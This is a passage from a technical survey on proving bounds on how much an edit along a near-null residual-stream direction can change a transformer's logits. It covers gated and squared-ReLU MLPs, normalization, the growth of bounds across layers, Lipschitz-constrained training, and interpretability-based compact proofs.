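Each small change is multiplied by the size of the other branch, as with queries and keys. The slope constant gives |Δs| ≤ 1.10·|Δg|. For the whole MLP, where g, u and s are now vectors with one entry per neuron and W_down is the output matrix,

‖Δout‖ ≤ ‖W_down‖ · (1.10·max|u|·‖Δg‖ + max|s|·‖Δu‖ + 1.10·‖Δg‖·max|Δu|)

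where each maximum is over the neurons.

This expression is unbounded unless u and s are bounded. If a neuron's gate and up readings both equal x, its output is close to x² for large positive x, so its slope is about 20 at x = 10 and 200 at x = 100. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2026) classifies layers by how quickly their sensitivity can grow with the size of the input. Without normalization, sensitivity doesn't grow for an ungated MLP, grows linearly for a gated one, and grows quadratically for attention.

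*How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* points out that each product can be bounded by the largest entry of either factor times the length of the other. The choice matters if the edit's effect is spread over many neurons. Suppose the up vector has length 30 and a largest entry of 8, and the direct term moves all 3,072 gate readings equally, with a total length of 0.028. Using the up vector's largest entry bounds u·Δg by 8 × 0.028 = 0.22, while using its length gives 30 × 0.028/√3,072 = 0.015. The entries of W_gate·v show how evenly the direct term is spread, so anyone with the weights can check which bound is tighter.

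### The same read gain with different readings

Suppose a single neuron receives the whole direct term, so that g and u each rise by 0.028. The table leaves out rescaling.

| Gate reading g | Up reading u | Δs·u | s·Δu | Δs·Δu | Change in the neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.062 | 0.001 | 0.066 |
| 2.4 | 40 | 1.23 | 0.062 | 0.001 | 1.29 |
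| −5 | 40 | −0.030 | −0.001 | −0.00002 | −0.031 |

The read gain is the same in every row, but the largest change is over 3,000 times the smallest. In the last row the gate is nearly closed, which suppresses most of the effect of the large up reading. W_down then multiplies each change by the neuron's output column.

The first row shows why testing a direction by itself can be misleading. *Dead Directions* (2026) works out a case where the gate, up and output matrices all have gain t for some direction. An input of size x along that direction alone produces an output of about ½t³x², which for small x is even smaller than you would expect from the gains. In real text, other directions also contribute to g and u, so the response is usually proportional to x.

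Gating also amplifies rescaling, because normalization scales both g and u. In the third row, scaling both readings up by 0.08% raises the output by about 0.18%, or 0.16 in absolute terms.

### Squared ReLU

Some models use an ungated MLP with squared ReLU, which squares positive pre-activations and sets negative ones to zero. A neuron with a positive pre-activation h behaves like a gated neuron whose two branches both equal h. If h changes by Δh, its output changes by 2h·Δh + (Δh)². For Δh = 0.028, this change is 0.029 when h = 0.5 and 2.8 when h = 50. A neuron whose pre-activation stays negative still contributes exactly zero to the change.

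The bound for the whole MLP is

‖Δout‖ ≤ ‖W_out‖ · (2·max(h, 0) + max|Δh|) · ‖Δh‖

where both maxima are over the neurons. It has no global constant either, which is why Newhouse and colleagues replaced squared ReLU with their scaled GELU.

### The limits that normalization supplies

A neuron's reading is the dot product of the normalized input with one row of the matrix. The normalized input has length at most √d, so the reading can't exceed √d times the length of that row. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* uses this to bound both SwiGLU and squared ReLU. But the paper's normalization layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so its final constants don't apply to ordinary RMSNorm.

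In the running example, suppose the longest row of each input matrix has length 2. Then no reading can exceed 27.7 × 2 ≈ 55. The next table compares this with a regional certificate, which checks that every reading is at most 8 and every vector of readings has length at most 30. The operator norms are 6 for every input matrix and 5 for the output matrix, and there are no biases.

| MLP | Limit on the output change, with checked readings | Limit from the weights alone |
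|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Squared ReLU | 4.2 | 89 |
| SwiGLU | 4.4 | 94 |

The last two limits in the right-hand column exceed 50, the smallest allowed length of the residual vector, so the proof would have no lower bound on that length at the next normalization.

The weight-only limits are loose mainly because they assume the input points exactly along a row of the matrix. For an input in a random direction, a reading is typically about as large as the row's norm, which is 2 here, while the limit is 55. The limit is larger by a factor of √d, which is 28 in this example and 64 in a model with d = 4,096.

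But some inputs line up with directions that the MLP amplifies. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) studies the SwiGLU block that creates massive activations in Llama 2 7B and describes it as a "directional quadratic amplifier". For a few output coordinates, the block multiplies the square of the input's component along one direction by a very large factor. Most tokens have almost no component along that direction, but a few have enough to produce massive activations. A limit of 8 taken from ordinary tokens could therefore fail on those few, so a regional certificate requires checking the readings at every token it covers.

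## How the bound grows across layers

The bounds for attention and MLPs each cover a single sublayer right after the edit. Later sublayers receive two changes. The skip path carries the original change forward along v, which every read-in matrix still reads weakly. But each sublayer also writes its response to that change into ordinary directions, which later sublayers read at full strength.

Suppose an edit adds a vector of length 2 along v. Each sublayer responds to the edit by writing a change 1% as long, and responds to any other change by writing one at most as long. The first sublayer writes 0.02 into an ordinary direction. The second writes another 0.02 in response to v and up to 0.02 in response to the first sublayer's change, so the total can reach 0.06. The total can reach 0.14 after the third sublayer and about 20 after the tenth, which is ten times the length of the edit.

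### The recursion

At any sublayer, let x be the residual vector in the original run and x + cv + s the vector in the edited run. Here s is the secondary change, and b(ℓ) is a limit on its length after ℓ sublayers. The change in the sublayer's output splits into two steps:

- Going from x to x + cv changes the output by at most ε|c|, where ε is the sublayer's response per unit of the edit. (This ε has nothing to do with the small constant inside normalization.)
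- Going from x + cv to x + cv + s changes it by at most L·b(ℓ), where L is the sublayer's Lipschitz constant, normalization included, on a region that contains both vectors.

The skip path then adds the old secondary change, so

b(ℓ+1) ≤ (1 + L) · b(ℓ) + ε|c|

Starting from b(0) = 0, the limit after n sublayers is

b(n) ≤ ε|c| · ((1 + L)ⁿ − 1) / L

When L is zero, the fraction equals n. The table gives this multiplier on ε|c| for several depths. GPT-2 Small has 24 sublayers, and an 80-layer model has 160.

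| L | 4 sublayers | 12 sublayers | 24 sublayers | 160 sublayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 21 | 88 | 42 million |
| 1 | 15 | 4,095 | 16.8 million | 1.5 × 10^48 |

For attention, b has to be the largest change at any token, and L has to be the constant for the worst token. A constant for the whole sequence would introduce a factor at every attention layer that grows with the length of the text.

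If the sublayers differ, each response is multiplied by the product of 1 + L over all the sublayers after it. With L = 1 and 24 sublayers, the first response grows by a factor of 8.4 million and accounts for half of the final bound, while the last isn't amplified. A small read gain therefore matters most at the first few matrices after the edit. These products are sensible weights for stacking the read-in matrices when looking for near-null directions.

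### The read gain each case demands

In the running example (removing a component of at most 2), suppose we allow the secondary changes to move any logit by at most 0.1. Residual vectors have length at least 50 and the longest row of the centered unembedding has length 4, so a secondary change of length 1 can move a logit by up to 27.7 × 4/50 = 2.2. The length of the secondary change after the last sublayer must therefore stay below 0.1/2.2 = 0.045.

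The next table assumes that all 24 sublayers respond to the edit like the GELU MLP from the earlier example, with checked readings. Only L varies.

| L | Largest response allowed at each sublayer | Read gain needed, ignoring rescaling | Largest removable component if the read gain is exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0019 | 0.0003 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00008 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.0000000004 | 0.0003 |

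The last column is needed because the rescaling term remains even if v lies in the exact kernel of every read-in matrix. In that case, removing a component of 2 can still change this MLP's output by 0.14, so ε, the response per unit of the edit, is 0.07 instead of zero. That output change is about 70 times what even the first row allows. Under these assumptions, this edit can't be certified, however small the read gain is. Removing a smaller component helps because the rescaling falls with the square of the component's size.

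The read gain in the bottom row is too small to be meaningful in 32-bit arithmetic, because storing the weights and v as 32-bit numbers introduces larger errors.

Rounding also gives a rough check on how realistic the recursion is. Rounding a number to 32-bit precision can change it by up to one part in 2²⁴. If each of 24 sublayers added an error of that relative size, the recursion with L = 1 would allow the total error to become as large as the residual vector. But when Wu and Xu switched a model from 32-bit arithmetic to FP16, whose rounding errors are about 8,000 times larger, the largest logit change averaged only 0.03. This suggests that disturbances grow far less on ordinary text than the recursion allows, though a certificate must also cover inputs on which they might grow more.

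### How large L is in practice

Bounds computed from weight norms usually give an L well above 1. For the GELU MLP in the running example, with normalization included, L is 6 × 5 × 1.129 × 27.7/50, or about 19.

With that L, the proof fails at the fourth sublayer. The first response is at most 0.29. The limit on the secondary change is 6 after the second sublayer and about 120 after the third. The latter is more than twice the guaranteed length of the residual vector, so the proof has no positive lower bound on the length of the vector that the fourth sublayer normalizes. With the same weights, residual vectors would need a length of 940 to bring L down to 1, and 9,400 to bring it down to 0.1.

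Residual vectors tend to get longer with depth. This tightens the bound because L is inversely proportional to the length. Suppose the length grows in proportion to depth, so that L is 1 at the first sublayer, 1/2 at the second and 1/24 at the last. The first response then grows by a factor of 12.5 by the end, compared with 8.4 million if L stayed at 1. A regional certificate can use this by including a length check at every sublayer.

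In the example, normalization also keeps every logit within 111 of the average, with or without the edit, so an edit can move a logit by at most 222 relative to the average. Any bound larger than 222 is therefore vacuous.

### Residual connections that limit the growth

Both the 1 and the L in 1 + L make the bound grow. *LipsFormer* calls a residual block "strictly expansive" if its branch responds to its input at all, so the bound rises with every block. A certificate needs the bound to be small, but for some proofs any finite constant is enough. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), for example, uses the 1 + L rule to argue that a transformer's embeddings have a finite constant.

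*LipsFormer* multiplies each branch by a learned factor that starts at 0.1 or 0.2. With L = 1, a factor of 0.1 reduces the multiplier for 24 sublayers from 16.8 million to 8.8. It also replaces LayerNorm with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it has no rescaling term. Its attention uses queries, keys and values of roughly unit length. The bound applies only at the start of training, because nothing limits the weights or the learned factors after that. The experiments are on images.

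To stop the product of constants from growing, *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* makes each residual connection a weighted average:

new x = (1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x)

where N is the number of connections. If every block has a constant of at most 1, so does the average, and so does a stack of any depth. In the recursion, each of 24 sublayers then adds only ε|c|/24, which makes the multiplier 1. The original change also shrinks along the skip path, to 36% of its size by the end. For attention to have a constant of 1, its inputs must have an RMS of at most 1, and the scores must be divided by d_head instead of √d_head.

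### Training with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues tested whether a language model can keep a small bound throughout training. They started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a GPT-2-sized model as quickly as possible. Their version has 145 million parameters and 24 residual connections. It uses the weighted average and the modified attention scaling, and also divides attention's output by 3. They removed the cap on the logits and all normalization of the residual stream, queries and keys.

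"Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants" limits the RMS of each token embedding to 1 and the norm of every other weight matrix to a chosen σ_max after every training step. The norm is the largest ratio of output RMS to input RMS, which is the operator norm adjusted for the matrix's shape. Spectral normalization enforces the limit by shrinking the whole matrix, while the spectral soft cap mainly reduces the large singular values. Both work well with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known operator norm, so the cap can be made strong enough to cancel the growth from each step.

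They compute the bound in three steps:

1. Limit the size of the activations. The embeddings start with an RMS of at most 1. An MLP can multiply the RMS by at most the product of its two weight norms, and attention by at most the product of its value and output norms. The weighted average combines each result with the old limit.
2. Limit each block's Lipschitz constant. For an MLP this is again a product of weight norms. For attention it also depends on the limits from step 1, because the largest value is multiplied by the largest query or key.
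3. Combine the blocks. If the constant so far is K and the next block's is L, the new constant is (1 − 1/24)·K + (1/24)·K·L.

The formula for the MLP's constant contains the extra division by 1.1289 mentioned earlier. Removing this division would raise every bound in the table by less than a factor of four, too little to matter at this scale.

| Model | σ_max | Bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation entry |
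|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10^134 | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer, retrained on text | none | 10^130 | 30.1% | 61 |

Only one model in the table has a small bound, 10, and it predicts the right token about half as often as the baseline. Most of that bound comes from a fixed factor of 8 that scales the final logits. Matching the baseline took σ_max = 16 and four times as much training text, and the bound rose to 10^264. The same architecture with no limit on its weights diverged during training.

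Even a bound of 10 isn't very small for a certificate. A change of length 2 in a 768-dimensional vector has an RMS of 0.072, so the bound allows the logits to change by an RMS of 0.72. If the whole change fell on a single logit out of roughly 50,000, that logit would move by about 160. A near-null direction would still need its own, much smaller limit.

The LipsFormer row also needs a correction. The formula for its attention contains N(N − 1), and *LipsFormer* defines N as the number of tokens. Newhouse and colleagues instead set N to 128, the number of coordinates in a head. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the correct N would make each attention layer's limit about 64 times larger, which adds about 22 orders of magnitude over 12 layers.

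On a much smaller task, the trade-off almost disappears. They trained a three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. It reached a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline twice as deep, which may not be carefully tuned. Their best loss, 1.20, came from a model with a bound of about 6.

### Where 10^264 comes from

Setting every weight norm to 16 in these formulas gives a bound of roughly 10^274, which is close enough to the reported figure to show what makes it so large. The twelve MLPs contribute about 12 orders of magnitude. Nearly all the rest comes from attention, whose limit contains the square of the activation limit from step 1. Without normalization, the activation limit grows about 47-fold per layer, so the limit for each attention layer is far larger than for the one before.

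Gu and colleagues derive the same pattern in general. The logarithm of the bound grows with the square of the depth in an unnormalized stack if activations can grow by a constant factor per layer and sensitivity grows with their size. For the architecture of Newhouse and colleagues, doubling the depth to 24 layers would raise the estimate from about 10^274 to about 10^750. With pre-normalization, the logarithm grows only in proportion to depth. Gu and colleagues also found that an unnormalized GPT-2 diverged during training, and that normalizing the inputs to the queries and keys prevented this.

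The measured activations suggest that the bound is very loose. By the last layer, the formulas allow an RMS of about 10^20, but the largest single entry over a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. The attention limits multiply these hypothetical activation sizes together, so most of the 264 orders of magnitude probably come from activation sizes that the model never reaches. This evidence is indirect, because a function can have small outputs and still have steep slopes.

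*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) measures sensitivity more directly, by tracking an estimated Lipschitz number as models with 6 to 96 layers train on web text. In GPT-2-like models, which normalize before each sublayer, the number stayed fairly stable and didn't grow exponentially with depth. In GPT-1-like models, which normalize after each sublayer, it became unstable and sometimes overflowed. These measurements agree with the evidence from rounding, but they don't prove a limit.

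The figures from Newhouse and colleagues don't transfer directly to a standard language model. Their models have no normalization, so they have no rescaling term, but they lack the limit that normalization puts on each sublayer's input. Their weighted average makes the bound grow more slowly than a plain skip path would with the same block constants. Their bound also covers a change in any direction at the embeddings, while a certificate for a near-null direction can start from a much smaller first response. For a standard model, one would have to compute the bound from its own weights and residual lengths.

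### Later attempts at smaller bounds

As of late 2026, no language model seems to have both a small proved bound and ordinary accuracy, though some later work has made progress on parts of the problem.

*Musec* (2026) limits singular values through the optimizer. In a medium-sized NanoGPT model trained at a high learning rate, the norms of the weight matrices reached 300 to 400 with plain Muon but stayed below 10 with clipping. For an MLP with two such matrices, clipping reduces the product of the norms from around 100,000 to below 100. This would shrink a whole-model bound by about three orders of magnitude per MLP, but a remaining factor of up to 100 per MLP would still make the bound far too large over 24 layers.

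Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, change the form of the block so that it can't amplify a difference. Their MLP computes

new x = x − τ · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

This block takes a gradient descent step on a convex function. If the step size τ is at most 2/‖W‖², the block never moves two inputs farther apart. At the largest step size, the branch alone has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the 1 + L rule gives a bound of 3 per block and about 280 billion for 24 blocks, while the true limit is 1. The rule is so far off because it ignores that the branch is subtracted from the skip path.

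They build attention in a similar way, using the same matrix for the scores and the values. The resulting transformer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the current token's vector, as long as everything it attends to stays fixed. For changes in the context, the constant is finite but depends on the depth and the range of inputs. Editing a token's vector in a language model generally changes the context too, because later tokens attend to the edited one. Their main theorem is that such models can approximate any function with the same kind of Lipschitz limits, but it doesn't establish how well they would learn language.

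Work on Lipschitz bounds is further along for image classifiers. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds to a billion parameters, and reports better accuracy and stronger certificates than earlier methods on datasets up to ImageNet. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such networks usually consist of layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product of the constants stays at 1 at any depth. Training then has to produce large margins between the classes. For ordinarily trained networks, they call the product of layer constants "overly pessimistic", and add that a better estimate doesn't by itself make the certificate large, because training hasn't pushed the decision boundary away from the inputs.

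## Ways to tighten the bound

The recursion treats the change each sublayer receives as if it pointed in the direction that sublayer amplifies most. It doesn't account for which directions earlier sublayers can write to, or for changes that cancel each other. A proof can use some of this information, but it then needs more computation or covers fewer inputs.

### Multiplying write and read matrices

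The last matrix in each sublayer, U, writes to the residual stream. If the edit changes U's input by Δz, the sublayer's output changes by UΔz. The skip path carries this change to a later read-in matrix W, whose direct response is proportional to WUΔz. The recursion in effect bounds the length of WUΔz by ‖W‖·‖U‖·‖Δz‖. Multiplying the two matrices first gives the bound ‖WU‖·‖Δz‖, which is never larger.

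For example, let W again be the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0.04, −0.03), which has singular values of 5 along (0.6, 0.8) and 0.05 along (0.8, −0.6). Let U have columns (3.2, −2.4) and (0.06, 0.08). Its operator norm is 4, so the product of the two norms is 20. But U writes almost entirely along the direction that W reads weakly. The matrix WU has rows (0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0), so its norm is 0.5, which is 40 times smaller than the product of the norms.

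If U wrote mainly along (0.6, 0.8), there would be no gain. For two large square matrices with independent random entries, ‖WU‖ is about 65% of ‖W‖·‖U‖, so unstructured weights give a modest gain.

The secondary change is a sum of writes from all the earlier sublayers, so a proof can sum ‖WU‖·‖Δz‖ over them. For an edit before the first layer of GPT-2 Small, this takes 564 matrix products, each computed only once. The guarantee covers the same inputs as before.

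The rescaling term stays the same. The activation function between an MLP's input and output matrices also prevents a proof from multiplying them together. The bound for a path through several MLPs therefore still contains a factor for each one, and can grow exponentially with depth, though from a smaller base.

### Bounding the Jacobian near given inputs

Multiplying the whole model's Jacobian at one input by v gives the exact response to a very small edit, including every secondary change and cancellation. Automatic differentiation computes this product with about as much compute as a few forward passes. But the result holds only for that input and for vanishingly small edits. Luo and colleagues define the local Lipschitz constant as the largest norm of the Jacobian anywhere in a region, so a proof has to cover every point in that region.

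One way to do this is to add a limit on the curvature. For an edit of size a,

change in the output ≤ |a| · ‖Jv‖ + ½a²H

where J is the Jacobian at the original input and H is a limit on the second derivative along v for all edits up to that size. Suppose the first-order response is 0.01 per unit of the edit and the tolerance is 0.1. The first term alone would allow an edit of size 10. If the best provable H is a million, the largest certified edit is about 0.0004. Certifying an edit of size 2 would need an H of 0.04 or less.

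The difficult part is now H, which has to hold through every layer. The guarantee also applies to only one text at a time, unless the region is large enough to contain several.

In the attention example, the size of the region containing the inputs determined whether the bound was useful, although *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that restricting inputs to a bounded region matters little in practice because a model has finitely many inputs.

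### Intervals, linear relaxations and zonotopes

Another approach is to track the set of possible values through the network, one operation at a time. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, stores a lower and an upper limit for each number. It is fast but ignores how the numbers depend on each other. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, even though x − x is always 0.

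Linear relaxation instead bounds each number between two linear functions of the input, so it computes x − x as exactly 0. For an edit of size a to a given text, every activation lies between two linear functions of a. A zonotope represents each number as a center plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1, and each nonlinear operation adds a new variable for its error. All these methods prove bounds that hold for every input in the starting set.

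Attention is difficult for linear relaxation because it multiplies queries by keys. Suppose a query entry q lies between 1 and 3 and a key entry k between 2 and 4. Two planes lie above the product qk everywhere in this range:

- 4q + k − 4, which is exact at q = 1, k = 4, but gives 10 instead of 6 at q = 3, k = 2.
- 2q + 3k − 6, which is exact at q = 3, k = 2, but gives 8 instead of 4 at q = 1, k = 4.

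Earlier verifiers always used the first plane. Taking the smaller of the two planes' values at each point is tighter, but the result is no longer linear, and the number of planes would grow exponentially from one operation to the next. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) express this minimum with a ReLU so that they can apply existing linear bounds for ReLU networks. One version of their method picks a plane by a fixed rule, and a slower version searches for the best combination. They ran 140 tasks on each of ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and the proofs became more precise on most tasks.

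Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, find the exact worst case for the softmax when each score has its own interval. They prove that the output is most extreme when every score is at one end of its interval. The output is largest when tokens with values above some cutoff have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. With K tokens sorted by value, there are only K + 1 cutoffs to try, instead of 2^K combinations of interval ends.

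For example, suppose three tokens have equal scores and values 1, 2 and 6, so the output is 3. If each score can move up or down by 0.1, the largest possible output is 3.21, reached by raising the third score and lowering the other two. This exact change of 0.21 is only slightly tighter than the earlier limit βr, which is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested this on small image classifiers and compared it with CROWN, a standard linear-relaxation method. On a 16-token model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with every pixel allowed to change by up to 0.03, CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images and the new method certified 77.8%. With ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, these shares fell to 3.3% and 12.9%. On clothing images, with an MLP after the attention layer, combining the two methods raised the certified share of all images from 5.6% to 14.0%.

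They also prove that no method using only separate score intervals can give a tighter bound. Any further improvement has to use relations between the scores, or between scores and values. For example, separate intervals don't capture the cancellation that occurs when an edit adds the same vector at every token.

### Semidefinite programming

Semidefinite programming optimizes over matrices that have no negative eigenvalues. To bound a Lipschitz constant, the solver searches for a way to write the difference between the two sides of the desired inequality as a sum of terms that can't be negative.

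A case with two ReLU neurons is small enough to do by hand. Both neurons receive the same input with a weight of 1 and different biases, and their output weights are 1 and −1. If the input changes by Δ, and the neurons' outputs change by a and b, then a(Δ − a) and b(Δ − b) can't be negative, because ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. The following holds for any three numbers:

Δ² − (a − b)² = 2a(Δ − a) + 2b(Δ − b) + (Δ − a − b)²

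No term on the right can be negative, so the output change a − b is never larger than the input change. This proves a Lipschitz constant of 1 for all inputs, while the product of norms gives √2 × √2 = 2. In a larger MLP, the solver must find a multiplier for each neuron (here both are 2), and the compute required grows quickly with the number of neurons. GELU needs slightly different inequalities because its slopes span a wider range, and gated MLPs and dot-product attention need their inputs restricted to a bounded region.

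*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds the output of an attention head without using a Lipschitz constant. The method introduces a new variable for each product of two unknowns, such as an attention weight and the movement of the token it applies to. It requires the matrix of these products to have no negative eigenvalues. This preserves much of the relation between where a head attends and what it reads there.

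Ataei tested bounds on all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, using five prompts. Each bound limited a head's output along one direction when each normalized token could move in any direction by a given percentage of its length. The table shows how far each bound exceeded the worst case found by search, as a fraction of the output's possible range. The figures are medians for a token that attends to itself and four earlier tokens.

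| Movement allowed | Intervals | CROWN | CROWN with optimized slopes | Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.098 |

The semidefinite bound was the tightest in every case tested. It took a median of 22 seconds per head and prompt, compared with at most 0.02 seconds for CROWN. For a token with twelve earlier ones, it took 382 seconds. Rounding in the solver can also make the bound invalid. In a preliminary run on small artificial heads, 230 of 60,154 supposed upper bounds were below a value the head could reach. Ataei therefore computes a corrected bound that stays valid even if the solver's answer is slightly wrong.

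Near-null edits might require much less computation than these tests suggest. For an edit just before the attention layer, the normalized vector can move only within the plane spanned by x and v. With thirteen tokens, the matrix would shrink from 2,510 rows to 40. This works only for the first attention layer, because secondary changes move the tokens in many other directions.

If an edit affects only one earlier token, the later tokens' queries don't change, and Ataei can compute the exact worst case in a median of 0.13 seconds per head. If the query can also change and each coordinate has its own interval, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens, so there is probably no fast exact method for all cases.

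Ataei also explains why CROWN and similar methods become loose. They bound each operation separately, so each can have a different worst-case input. For example, LayerNorm squares each of the 768 centered coordinates and averages the squares. If the vector can move by a fixed length, any one coordinate could account for nearly all of the movement. Bounding the coordinates separately counts this worst case for all 768 at once, which makes the bound on the second-order change in the variance 767 times too large.

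To measure this in a trained model, Ataei used CROWN to bound the part of a GPT-2 block's response that a linear approximation leaves out, which is the part H has to limit. The bound was typically more than a hundred times the largest value found. The semidefinite method avoids much of this looseness within a head, but Ataei leaves extending it through several layers to future work.

### Proofs built from an explanation of the model

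A proof can also be tighter if it uses knowledge of how the model performs its task. Working this out from the model's weights is called mechanistic interpretability. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on transformers small enough to check completely in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* studies 151 models, each trained from a different random seed to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention layer with a single head, a 32-dimensional residual stream, and no MLP, normalization or biases. The models get 99.92% of inputs right on average. The goal was to prove a lower bound on this accuracy with as little computation as possible.

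In these models, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Each increase of one in the integer multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4. Nearly all of this preference is captured by the largest singular value of the product of the embedding, query and key matrices, which is about 7,800, while the next is about 13. The direct path from the embedding to the unembedding adds a little noise to the logits.

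Researchers often test such an explanation by ablation, which means replacing the unexplained parts with zeros or averages and checking whether the model still works. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a worst-case version of this, in which the unexplained parts take whichever of their possible values would do the most damage. An input counts as correct only if the model would still give the right answer.

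"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" presents 102 proof strategies. One runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. Another, the "cubic" proof, checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and shows that these cover the rest. Each of the other 100 combines one of ten ways to bound the errors in the attention scores with one of five ways to handle the direct path, with or without a technique called mean-plus-difference.

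These shorter proofs treat all numbers well below the maximum the same way. They don't cover inputs where the second-largest number is too close to the largest, which made up about 7% of inputs for one model. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Proved accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Shorter than cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
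| The same, without mean-plus-difference | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Approximate attention scores | 67.5% | 4 million |
| The same, with errors limited by singular values alone | 28.4% | 4 million |
| Approximate direct path | 63.3% | 2 million |
| The same, with errors limited by singular values alone | 0.00034% | 2 million |

The proof in the last row shows that a model gets about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs right. It uses the same explanation of the model as the row above and differs only in how it treats the leftover error. With singular values alone, the proof can't rule out that the direct path overrides the attention head on almost every input. The better version uses the fact that only differences between logits matter. For a row vector a and a matrix B, any two entries of aB differ by at most the sum over k of |a_k| times the spread of row k of B (its largest entry minus its smallest).

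Mean-plus-difference helps when two parts of a model depend on the same quantity. Suppose f is 0 or 0.2 when y = 1, and 10 or 10.2 when y = 2, while g is 0 or 0.1 when y = 1, and −10 or −9.9 when y = 2. The sum f + g is never below 0. Minimizing f and g separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 10 = −10, because it uses y = 1 for f and y = 2 for g. Mean-plus-difference subtracts the average of f for each y, which is 0.1 or 10.1, from f and adds it to g. The remainder of f is at least −0.1 and the new g is at least 0.1, so the lower bound is 0, the true minimum. The same idea could tighten a certificate when two sublayers respond to an edit in opposite ways.

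An explanation of how the model works must also be accurate to help tighten the bound. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for models whose attention scores were closer to the simple one-direction description.

### Errors that compound

The error in the attention scores was the hardest part to shorten. After removing the main structure from the embedding, query and key matrices, Gross and colleagues had a product of four matrices that look like noise. They needed to bound how much this product could change the difference between two scores. The table gives the bounds for one model, before the usual division by √d_head.

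| Method | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and compare entries (exact) | 1.85 |
| Multiply all four, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Multiply into two matrices, then use row spreads | 7.9 |
| Multiply the four operator norms | 43 |
| Use row spreads without multiplying any matrices | 97 |
| Multiply the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 |

Each increase of one in a number raises its score by about 7. With a limit of 43, the proof can't rule out that the head gives a higher score to a number six below the maximum than to the maximum itself. A limit of 2,732 rules out nothing, because the score rises by only about 440 over the whole range from 0 to 63.

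Multiplying the matrices before taking the norm reduces the bound here by a factor of four, from 43 to 10.7, which is still almost six times the true value.

Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. Each matrix has a small error, and in practice the errors don't line up. But nobody has a short explanation of why they don't, so a short proof has to assume that they might. The only remedy they found was to multiply at least some of the matrices, which makes the proof longer. They suspect that for many networks no short explanation exists.

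This happened within a single attention layer, where every step is a matrix multiplication. A certificate for a near-null direction has the same problem across dozens of sublayers, and the nonlinear functions between them prevent the proof from simply multiplying the matrices together. Gross and colleagues leave larger models, MLPs and normalization to future work.

### Average-case estimates

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case ablations with "typical-case heuristic guarantees", based on work by Christiano, Neyman and Xu. This approach treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason why they aren't.

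In the recursion, this means assuming that each new change is perpendicular to those already present. The squares of the lengths then add, instead of the lengths themselves:

b(ℓ+1)² = (1 + L²) · b(ℓ)² + (εc)²

The table compares the multipliers on ε|c| after 24 sublayers.

| L | Worst case | Perpendicular changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 88 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |

A realistic L would also be smaller than the worst-case L, because a typical change doesn't point in the direction a sublayer amplifies most. Such an estimate could explain why rounding errors have so little effect in practice and help someone decide which directions to test.

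But this estimate assumes independence, so it isn't a certificate. Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of their four noise-like matrices with random numbers drawn from the same distributions. The largest difference between two scores then averaged about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The true value of 1.85 is four standard deviations higher, so even these matrices had some structure that the estimate would miss. The estimate is still much closer to the true value than the bound of 97 from the row-spread proof that takes the least compute.

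A proved average is stronger than a heuristic estimate, but it still allows exceptions. If someone proved that an edit moves a logit by 0.001 on average over some distribution of texts, it could move that logit by 0.1 or more on at most 1% of them, and the proof wouldn't identify which ones.

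## How much of the residual stream can be certified

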